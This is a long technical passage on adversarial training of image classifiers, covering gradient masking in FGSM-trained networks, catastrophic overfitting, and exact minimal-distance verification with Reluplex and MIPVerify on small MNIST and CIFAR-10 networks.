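Kurakin and colleagues trained the ImageNet network in that comparison on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, with ε up to 16. Its error rate against the same attack at ε = 16 was 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues then added a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the limit. The error rates rose to 64.8% and 80.0%, which reduced the advantage of training from 43 percentage points to 15. Kurakin and colleagues had already found almost no advantage against a stronger iterative attack, with 1.5% accuracy after one-step training and 0.7% without it.

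An attack with two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, lower than that of a random step followed by one gradient step. The slopes at the original image were therefore a worse guide than a random direction. In the two-pixel example, too, both slopes are wrong at the image, while at a random point in the ball both are right about half the time.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the masking directly. On the undefended network, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the single step was weak because the gradient pointed the wrong way, not because it had become small, as it does on a staircase.

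They repeated the test on MNIST at ε = 0.3, using the network's predicted class instead of the true label to avoid label leaking. A transfer attack here uses FGSM images computed on a different network.

| MNIST network | FGSM error, undefended | FGSM error, FGSM-trained | With random first step, FGSM-trained | Best transfer attack, FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 64.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
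| B, convolutional, with input dropout | 85.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 92.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

On network C, transferred images caused eight times as many errors as a direct FGSM attack. The exception is network B, which was trained with input dropout, a method that deletes random pixels. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that input dropout makes the training attacks more varied, though adding it to the other networks helped only slightly.

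All the attacks in the table take one gradient step, so the error rates may be far below what a stronger attack would cause. Tramèr and colleagues trained network A on the attack with the random first step. The network then classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

Their remedy was to generate some of the training attacks using other networks with fixed weights, so that training could not weaken those attacks. This lowered the ImageNet network's error rate under the worst transfer attack from 40.8% to about 34%, but direct attacks with a random first step or many steps succeeded about as often as before.

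### Why one step can be enough when ε is small

FGSM finds the exact worst change to an image if the slopes of the loss are the same throughout the ε-ball, and over a short distance they nearly are. On a smooth loss surface, halving ε halves the change in loss predicted from the slopes but cuts the prediction error to about a quarter. The surface would also have to bend more sharply to hide adversarial examples from a shorter step. Mądry and colleagues therefore considered FGSM a reasonable training attack at small ε, where its adversarial examples are close to those of PGD.

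Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 at every L∞ limit from 1/255 to 16/255. FGSM training was almost as good as ten-step PGD training up to 6/255, but plain FGSM training failed at larger limits.

One-step training can also work at larger limits on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained small networks at ε = 0.3, using either 40-step PGD or a single step from a random starting point. An exact verifier proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within 0.1 for the one-step network, and 96.7% for the PGD network, so this robustness cannot be an artefact of any attack. The verifier was too slow to use at 0.3, where the networks' accuracies under a PGD attack were 88.8% and 89.9% respectively. Wong and colleagues did not verify an undefended network, so the proof shows that the two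 methods were equally good at 0.1, but not how much either increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also found that failed FGSM training often begins well. Accuracy under PGD rises for a while and then suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting, since the network overfits to the training attack. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacking each with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

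| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

So one-step training can produce robustness to PGD, but a researcher who tests only the final network may miss it. Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by exposing the network to changes throughout the ε-ball, whereas plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε.

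Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. When they ran PGD training but pushed each pixel of the final image to its limit in one direction or the other, accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the ball did not matter. They argued that the random start helps because it makes the average change shorter in L2, and slopes predict the effect of a shorter change better. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). The random start raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

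One run at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM had been about as good an attack as PGD. In the same epoch, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ε-ball dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

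This can happen even in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The filter had much the same effect as the ripple in the two-pixel example. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible, but when they added a penalty for gradients that vary within the ball, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at 32/255. This is good evidence that the bending of the loss surface causes the failure.

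The collapse can also happen without the sign step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it with a one-step version of DeepFool. The damage can be reversed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checked for a collapse every 20 batches and used short bursts of PGD training to restore robustness.

### Why training does not reverse the collapse

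In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied how the weights move during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, saving the network every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and tested points on the straight line between the average and the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss differs so little, training hardly pushes the weights back. This helps explain why the network doesn't recover, but is a weaker explanation of why the weights move away in the first place. Pan attributes the movement to random drift in some one-step methods, but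 found a persistent push in plain FGSM training that eventually moves the average too.

The proposed remedy is a guard that resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan combined it with a stronger one-step method, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. Without the guard, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, with AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5% in those two. With the guard, none of four runs collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%. Multi-step training reached 50.49% with weight averaging and 44.33% without it, so the guarded method matched the better multi-step result in about half the training time.

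Four runs are too few to show that the guard is reliable. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The guard also did little for plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.3%.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
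- **A transfer attack beats a direct one.** The direct attacker knows everything the transfer attacker knows, and the network's weights as well.
- **An attack without any limit on the change fails on some images.** With no limit, the attacker can replace an image with one from another class.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the ε-ball.
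- **A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.** The larger ball contains every change that the smaller one allows.

FGSM-trained networks show at least two of these signs when FGSM is the direct attack. Transferred images fooled most of the MNIST networks more often than direct ones did, and on ImageNet accuracy under FGSM rose between ε = 2 and ε = 8. But the first test would not have revealed the problem, because PGD is a far stronger attack than FGSM on these networks. The masking affects the gradient at the original image, and PGD soon leaves that point. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so a network can show none of the signs and still have masked gradients.

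### Can multi-step training fail in the same way?

In principle, a network can learn to mislead a multi-step attack, because its weights determine the direction of every step. But it would have to do so along the attack's whole path and from many random starts, which is harder than distorting the loss surface around a single point.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training on two-step PGD, with steps of ε/2, also collapsed on CIFAR-10, though at larger limits than FGSM training. So did the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. The penalty on varying gradients prevented the collapse of two-step training at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported no collapse with ten-step training at any limit up to 16/255, where accuracy under 50-step PGD was still 30.7%.

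Pan's results show that a few extra steps do not guarantee a strong attack. As the FGSM-trained network collapsed, its accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD found adversarial examples for most images. The three-step attack was also weaker because its steps of 2/255 could not cover the full limit of 8/255. Even 50-step PGD overstated robustness on the two collapsed runs of the stronger method, giving an accuracy of about 25%, more than three times the AutoAttack figure.

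The seven-step CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues look quite different from the collapsed ones. The wide network's accuracy falls gradually as the attack gets stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, with no sudden drop when the attack takes more steps than the seven used in training. This rules out a collapse that hides adversarial examples from a seven-step attack but not from a 20-step one. It doesn't rule out masking that also defeats longer PGD attacks, which would produce the same figures. The MNIST network's misleading PGD results under an L2 limit show that multi-step training can cause such masking.

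## Proven minimal distances on one small MNIST network

If a network is small enough to analyse, an exact verifier can rule out even masking that defeats long PGD attacks. In 2017 Carlini and colleagues used one to measure minimal adversarial distances on a small MNIST network and on a copy hardened with multi-step adversarial training. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes their work as the first serious calculation of exact distances. In the 35 cases that the verifier solved on both networks, the mean minimal L∞ distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2.

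### How Reluplex decides whether an adversarial example exists

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the verifier in *Reluplex* and first applied it to 45 networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Reluplex takes a list of conditions and either finds an input that meets them all or proves that no such input exists. To find out whether an L∞ change of at most δ can make a network read an image as a 3, a researcher would list these conditions:

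- Every pixel is within δ of its original value and between 0 and 1.
- Every unit's input is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant.
- Every ReLU unit's output equals its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.
- The network's score for "3" is higher than its score for any other digit.

Without the ReLU condition, these are all linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, solves quickly. A ReLU unit is also linear if the verifier knows whether the unit is active (positive input) or inactive. The verifier could try every combination, but a network with 72 units has 2⁷², or nearly 5 × 10²¹.

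Reluplex usually needs far fewer. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them disagree:

1. The simplex method looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions.
2. Where a unit's output does not match its input, Reluplex changes one of the two to fit the other. This may break a linear condition, which Reluplex then repairs in turn.
3. If the same unit has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into one version with the unit active and one with it inactive.
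4. Throughout the search, Reluplex narrows down the range of values each variable can take. A unit whose input cannot rise above zero must be inactive, so it needs no split.

On the aircraft networks, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the units. The search ends when Reluplex finds an input that meets every condition or when every branch has led to a contradiction.

The two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections can illustrate a split if its score includes a ReLU unit:

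3a − b − 0.5 − 4 · max(0, b − 0.5)

The image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 still scores 0.6, because the unit is inactive there. With δ = 0.12, a can fall to 0.38 and b can rise to 0.52, so the unit may be active or inactive. If it is inactive, b is at most 0.5 and the lowest score is 1.14 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.14. If it is active, the lowest score is 1.14 − 0.52 − 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.04. Both are above zero, so there is no adversarial example within 0.12. With δ = 0.13, a can fall to 0.37 and b can rise to 0.53. The unit is active at those values and the score is −0.04, so this image is an adversarial example.

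### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

A binary search turns these answers into a minimal distance. Carlini and colleagues began each search with an adversarial example from an ordinary attack, so the minimal distance had to lie between zero and that example's distance. They ran Reluplex with δ at the midpoint, which became the new upper limit if Reluplex found an adversarial example and the new lower limit if it proved that none existed. They stopped when the limits were at most 0.001 apart and reported the upper one.

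In the two-pixel example, lowering a and raising b by 0.15 each fools the classifier, so the search can start from 0.15. The first midpoint, 0.075, is too small, and so is the next, 0.1125, but 0.13125 is large enough. After eight runs the search returns 0.1254, slightly above the true minimal distance of 0.125.

The existing version of Reluplex supported only L∞ limits, which are simple bounds on each pixel. An L1 limit involves absolute values, which are not linear. Carlini and colleagues got around this by writing the absolute value of a change z as a ReLU unit minus a linear term:

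|z| = max(0, 2z) − z

For z = 2 this gives 4 − 2 = 2, and for z = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. Reluplex needed no changes, but the encoding adds 784 ReLU units, one per pixel, to a network that has fewer than 100. L1 searches also start from larger distances, so they need more runs of Reluplex. Reaching a precision of 0.001 takes 13 runs from a starting distance of 7.5, compared with 8 from 0.2.

### Two networks and ten images

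The undefended network was fully connected, with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and reached 97% accuracy on MNIST. The hardened copy had the same design but was trained with the method that Mądry and colleagues had proposed. Reluplex could handle only a few hundred units, far fewer than their MNIST network had.

Carlini and colleagues arbitrarily picked ten images from the MNIST test set. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. That made 90 cases for each network and norm, or 360 in total. Reluplex solved 189 of them before running out of time.

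The starting points came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients as PGD does but has a different goal. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. It minimises

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′),

where d is the distance from the original image, c is a weight, and g is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the chosen class. Once the chosen class is ahead, g is zero. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed the attack for L2, and the study adapted it to L∞ and L1.

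| Network and norm | Cases solved | Exact distance, solved cases | Attack distance, solved cases | Smallest distance found, all 90 cases | Attack distance, all 90 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, L∞ | 38 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Hardened, L∞ | 81 | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| Undefended, L1 | 6 | 1.731 | 1.94 | 7.492 | 7.551 |
| Hardened, L1 | 64 | 6.36 | 6.44 | 8.128 | 8.187 |

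All distances in the table are means. For cases that timed out, the "smallest distance found" is the last upper limit of the binary search, so the minimal distance may be smaller.

### The gain in L∞

The exact distances of the two networks in the table are not directly comparable because they cover different cases. The hardened network's mean includes 46 cases that Reluplex could not solve on the undefended network. On the 35 cases solved for both, the mean distance was 0.039 for the undefended network and 0.165 for the hardened one. Carlini and colleagues call this an improvement of 423%, but the hardened network's mean is 4.23 times the undefended network's, which is an increase of 323%. Allowing for rounding and the limited precision of the search, the ratio is between 4.1 and 4.4.

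The Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have given nearly the same answer. Its mean distance on these 35 cases rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. That is a rise of 0.138, compared with 0.126 for the exact distances, so about 9% of the apparent rise was an artefact. Reluplex improved on the attack's distances by about the same amount on both networks, an average of 11.2% on the hardened one and 12.3% on the undefended one. Masking would have made the attack overestimate the distance by much more on the hardened network. Carlini and colleagues concluded that training on a strong iterative attack had not overfitted the network to that attack.

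In many cases the attack missed by more than the average, and the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found. On the hardened network, the exact distances for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. The gradient at the original image had pointed away from the closest adversarial example, so the attack ended at a worse local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the closest example, the attack found it much more often. Gradients can point an attack in the wrong direction on particular images even when they work well on average, so an attack-based estimate of the minimal distance for a single image may be far too high.

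The hardened network was less robust than the undefended one in 7 of the 35 cases, where its minimal distance was 12.8% smaller on average. If the undefended network's distances in those seven cases were near its overall mean, the distances in the other 28 must have increased about fivefold on average. Each image has only nine wrong labels, so the 35 cases could come from as few as four images, and all seven that got worse could come from one. Carlini and colleagues saw these seven cases as a reason to test defences on many more points.

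### Can rounding errors undermine the proof?

For each exact distance, anyone can check the adversarial example at the upper limit by running it through the network, but the claim that no closer one exists depends on Reluplex working correctly. The algorithm is sound in exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. To limit the rounding error, Katz and colleagues measured how much had accumulated after every 5,000 of the simplex method's main steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

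In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can lead a complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches an answer given enough time, to make robustness claims that some inputs contradict, and they gave an efficient method for finding such inputs. Small rounding errors are unlikely to explain the fourfold gain, though, because Reluplex would have to have missed much closer adversarial examples in most of the 35 cases on the hardened network.

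### The cases that timed out

The 35 shared cases are mostly ones where the undefended network was easy to fool, so they are not typical of all 90, and training may have had more room to improve them. Reluplex solved only 38 of the 90 cases on the undefended network, with a mean distance of 0.038. The other 52 had a mean upper bound of about 0.078, twice as large.

Over all 90 cases, the mean upper bound rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Upper bounds alone would not prove a gain, but Reluplex solved all but nine cases on the hardened network, which is enough to prove one. The undefended network's true mean distance is at most 0.061, and the hardened network's is at least 0.172, the value it would have if all nine unsolved distances were zero. The true mean therefore rose by a factor of at least 2.8. This is less than 4.2, but it does not depend on which cases the verifier solved.

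Surprisingly, the hardened network was easier to verify. Its searches covered much larger distances than those on the undefended network, and a larger δ normally leaves more ReLU units undecided. For one input to an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Yet more than twice as many searches finished on the hardened MNIST network in L∞, and more than ten times as many in L1.

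Carlini and colleagues suspected that the hardened network made less use of its ReLU units' switching between active and inactive. They counted the units that switched between each original image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. This does not fully rule out the explanation, because a verifier has to consider every unit that could switch anywhere within the limit, not only those that differ between the two images. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found that the number of units that could switch within the limit is a good guide to how long verification takes.

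Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network's weights sparser, as Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) report in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Exact verifiers then have fewer variables to handle. But the effect may be specific to this pair of networks or to Reluplex, since Bosman, Berger and colleagues, using newer verifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found that adversarial training generally made verification require more computation.

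### Distance to a chosen label and distance to the nearest one

The study's averages weight all nine wrong labels equally, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer will choose the nearest one. The mean distance can therefore rise without making that attack harder. Suppose one wrong label is 0.03 away from an image and the other eight are 0.10 away. If training doubles the eight larger distances and leaves the smallest unchanged, the mean rises from 0.092 to 0.181, but a change of 0.03 still causes a misclassification. Similarly, the seven cases that got worse do not show that any image became easier to misclassify, because a label may have moved closer without becoming the nearest.

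The increase in the minimal adversarial distance itself could therefore be larger or smaller than a factor of 4.2. An image's minimal distance is the smallest of its nine distances, which the published averages don't show.

The proven distances do limit how robust the hardened network can be. An image's distance to its nearest wrong label is at most its average distance to all nine wrong labels, so the mean distance to the nearest label over the ten images is at most 0.203. If seven or more images had a minimal distance above 0.3, that mean would exceed 0.21. At least four of the ten therefore have an adversarial example within 0.3, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

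Carlini and colleagues do not state the ε they used in training, so it is hard to say whether that counts as a failure. If ε was 0.3, the adversarially trained network falls well short of its target on these images, but if it was 0.1, the network may have exceeded its target.

They also leave out the hardened network's accuracy on unmodified images, which is a more serious gap. The attack could make the hardened network output every wrong label for every image, so the network had not collapsed into giving one answer for every image, as the smallest MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did. But it was small, and it may have lost some accuracy in exchange for its larger distances. Anyone using it would need to know whether it still classified 97% of digits correctly or, say, 85%.

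### Little sign of a gain in L1

The mean upper bound rose much less for L1, from 7.49 to 8.13 over all 90 cases, a factor of 1.08. This is mostly a comparison between attack results, because Reluplex timed out on 84 of the 90 undefended cases and barely reduced the attack's average distance.

These figures don't establish whether the mean L1 distance rose or fell. The 64 solved cases imply that the hardened network's true mean is at least 4.5, which is below the undefended network's upper bound of 7.49, so the mean may have fallen. It may also have risen by much more than 8%, if the attack did badly on the unsolved undefended cases. Reluplex improved on the attack by an average of 35% on the six undefended cases it solved, compared with 6% on the hardened network's 64. Six cases are too few to support a conclusion, and Carlini and colleagues left L1 out of their assessment of the defence.

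A large gain in L∞ distance with little or no gain in L1 distance would not be surprising after training with an L∞ limit. In a linear classifier, such training reduces the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which determines the L∞ distance, but it can leave the largest slope, which determines the L1 distance, unchanged. The L1 distance divided by the L∞ distance equals that sum divided by the largest slope, which is roughly the number of pixels the classifier relies on. For the upper bounds here, this ratio falls from about 123 to 40. Real networks are not linear, so this is only suggestive, but a network that relies on fewer pixels would be harder to fool with a faint change to the whole image and not much harder with a strong change to a few pixels. Later work on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released also found weaknesses outside L∞.

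### What a proof against every attack covers

Carlini and colleagues proposed using exact distances to measure a defence "regardless of the attack to be used against it", and believed theirs was the first proof that a defence had increased robustness. In the solved cases, the distances do hold for any attack. If Reluplex proves that no change below 0.16 makes the hardened network classify a certain 7 as a 1, no future attack can cause that error with a change below 0.16.

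Each proof covers only one set of weights, one image, one target label and one norm. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) warned in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that robustness at the points a verifier checks does not necessarily carry over to other points. Ten images are one thousandth of the MNIST test set. Even if they had been a random sample and all ten had become harder to fool, up to 26% of test images could still have become easier to fool (at 95% confidence).

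The study also trained only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, but the share of 100 images that a verifier could certify at an L∞ limit of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

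Small differences in distance can produce such a large spread in certified shares, because the mean share fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Random seeds are therefore unlikely to explain a threefold or fourfold rise in L∞ distance, although they could easily explain an 8% difference in L1 distance. Le and Cao used a different design and no adversarial training, so their results are only a rough guide to variation among hardened networks.

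Better verifiers later made larger exact studies possible. Tjeng and colleagues built a solver that found minimal L∞ distances for chosen labels 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Using still newer verifiers, Bosman and colleagues tested networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training significantly increased the distances in most cases.

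## Exact distances on 18 small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks

Carlini and colleagues proved the factor of 4.2 on one pair of MNIST networks and ten images. Later work used a faster kind of exact verifier on thousands of images, with networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On six pairs of networks, attacks overestimated the minimal L∞ distance slightly more after multi-step adversarial training than after ordinary training. This difference would inflate the apparent gain in robustness by about 4% at most.

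### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is the problem of minimising a quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the search for the nearest adversarial example in this form and released their verifier as MIPVerify. The quantity to minimise is a distance t, with two conditions for every pixel j:

t ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and t ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ

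The L∞ distance between the original image x and the altered image x′ is the smallest t such that no pixel changes by more than t. Further conditions keep the pixels in their valid range and require some wrong class to have the highest score. Using L1 distance adds one variable per pixel, while using L2 distance makes the objective quadratic and requires a different solver.

Whole numbers come in with the ReLU units. Suppose a unit's input z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program gives the unit an output r and a switch s, which is either 0 or 1, and imposes four conditions:

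r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l(1 − s)

When s = 0, the first and third conditions force r to be zero, and when s = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal z. A unit whose range of z excludes zero is always on or always off, so it needs no switch.

The solver first lets every switch take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose solution is a lower bound on the minimal distance. The solver then fixes switches at 0 or 1, one at a time, and drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example already found. When no branch is left, the best adversarial example found is the nearest one.

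How well this works depends on the ranges l and u. The two-pixel classifier with a ReLU unit from the previous section computes 3a − b − 0.5 − 4 · max(0, b − 0.5), and the image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 has a minimal distance of 0.125. If b is only known to lie between 0 and 1, then z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With the switch at 0.4, the relaxed conditions allow a ReLU output of 0.2 even at the original image, where the true output is zero. This lowers the score there from 0.6 to −0.2, so the relaxation gives only the trivial lower bound of zero on the distance.

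An attack has already succeeded with a change of 0.15, which narrows the range of z to between −0.25 and 0.05. This raises the lower bound to 0.107. With the switch fixed at 0, the smallest successful change is 0.167, which is larger than the attack's 0.15. With the switch fixed at 1, it is 0.125, so the search ends with 0.125 as the smallest successful change overall.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into computing tight ranges. Their verifier gets rough ranges from interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for units that remain undecided. On one MNIST network, checking an image at an L∞ limit of 0.1 took 3.5 seconds on average. It took 58 seconds when the verifier computed the ranges without using the limit on the change, and 77 minutes when it replaced l and u with a symmetric range of −M to M.

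### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues used the verifier to check whether each image in the MNIST test set has an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1. They tested two networks, both trained on PGD examples with an added penalty that pushes weights towards zero. One is fully connected, with two layers of 200 hidden units, and the other has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units.

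| PGD-trained MNIST network | Training ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.15 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |

The verifier reached a definite result for every image on the fully connected network. The network's true robust accuracy is 90.26%, and PGD overstated this by only 0.71 percentage points. But 572 images that the network classified correctly had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit, and PGD failed to find one for 71 of these images, about one in eight. On the convolutional network, the verifier reached its 20-minute time limit on 3% of images, so the true error is known only as a range.

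PGD missed more adversarial examples at larger limits. On four convolutional networks trained instead to minimise a proven upper bound on the loss, PGD understated the true error by 0.3 percentage points at a limit of 0.1, 1.1 at 0.2, 3.1 at 0.3 and 9.8 at 0.4. The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example was only just inside the limit. Tjeng and colleagues expected this pattern, because PGD succeeds only if its random start lies in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Those regions are likely to be small when the nearest adversarial example is close to the limit.

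They pointed out that this could make a network look robust under PGD even though it was still vulnerable, if training moved many adversarial examples to just inside the limit. Its robust accuracy at that one ε would be badly inflated, because an image with a minimal distance of 0.29 would count as safe at 0.3. The error in its minimal distances would be small, so measuring the distance itself avoids the problem.

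### Six designs, each trained in three ways

Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify to measure how far ordinary attacks overshoot the minimal distance. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways: on ordinary images, on PGD examples, and on PGD examples with pruning and an extra loss term that discourages ReLU units from switching. The 18 networks have 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. The largest design, MNIST A, has one hidden layer of 100 units, and the others have one or two small convolutional layers. The training attack took 200 steps, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

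They attacked 2,241 MNIST test images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images on each network, using seven methods:

- PGD and the basic iterative method, a close relative of it
- FGSM
- DeepFool
- the Carlini-Wagner attack
- the Brendel-Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary between classes
- uniform random noise

For each image, they kept the smallest change that any of the seven attacks had found. MIPVerify then searched for the true minimum, spending up to two hours on each image that a short run had not settled. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. These distances are to the nearest image that the network labels differently, whereas Carlini and colleagues measured distances to chosen wrong labels. Like this study, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that minimise the size of the change.

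The table gives the results for ordinary training and plain PGD training. "Overshoot" is the percentage by which the mean distance found by the attacks exceeded the mean exact distance.

| Design | Parameters | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, PGD-trained | Overshoot, undefended | Overshoot, PGD-trained | Inflation of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 95.87% | 94.24% | 1.51% | 2.48% | 1.0% |
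| MNIST B | 2,674 | 89.63% | 84.54% | 3.38% | 4.34% | 0.9% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 90.71% | 87.35% | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 53.98% | 50.77% | 1.62% | 4.42% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 55.81% | 51.35% | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 47.85% | 45.19% | 2.11% | 3.10% | 1.0% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The attacks distort the comparison between two networks only if they overshoot by a different proportion on each. For MNIST C, they multiply the true ratio of distances by 1.0876 / 1.0452, or 1.041. If training had exactly doubled the distance, the attacks would have measured a factor of 2.08.

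The overshoot was larger on the PGD-trained network in all six designs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Multi-step training seems to make attacks slightly worse at finding the nearest adversarial example. If it caused the kind of gradient masking that FGSM training does, the distances found by attacks would be several times too large.

More computation made little difference. With settings that required less computation, the same attacks took about eight hours on one ordinary computer, and the largest overshoot was 3.9%. PGD training does not always make attacks less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 networks with pruning and the extra loss term, the average overshoot was 1.3%, compared with 1.7% on the undefended networks.

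Using several attacks mattered more. PGD alone overshot by an average of 11.0% over the nine MNIST networks and 19.4% over the nine CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM overshot by 44% and 32%, and random noise by 414% and 1,207%. These averages mix all three kinds of training, so they do not directly measure the inflation. But PGD's overshoot typically varied by 4 to 6 percentage points between networks, so a comparison based on PGD alone could plausibly be wrong by around 10%.

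### How far the distances moved

The attacks overshoot the exact distances by only a few per cent, so they can measure the gain from adversarial training on these networks, but the overshoot does not show how large that gain is. Marro and Lombardi were studying attacks rather than defences, and their tables leave out the mean distances. *UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) provides the distance for every image and attack, together with MIPVerify's bounds. The means can be calculated from these files, but the published description does not state them.

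The best available clue is a set of scatter plots in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022), a thesis on the same experiments. Each plot compares the exact distances for one network with the distances found by the attacks, and its scale extends roughly to the largest distance.

| Design | Last mark on the scale, undefended | Last mark on the scale, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.08 | 0.20 |
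| MNIST B | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| MNIST C | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 A | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 B | 0.025 | 0.05 |
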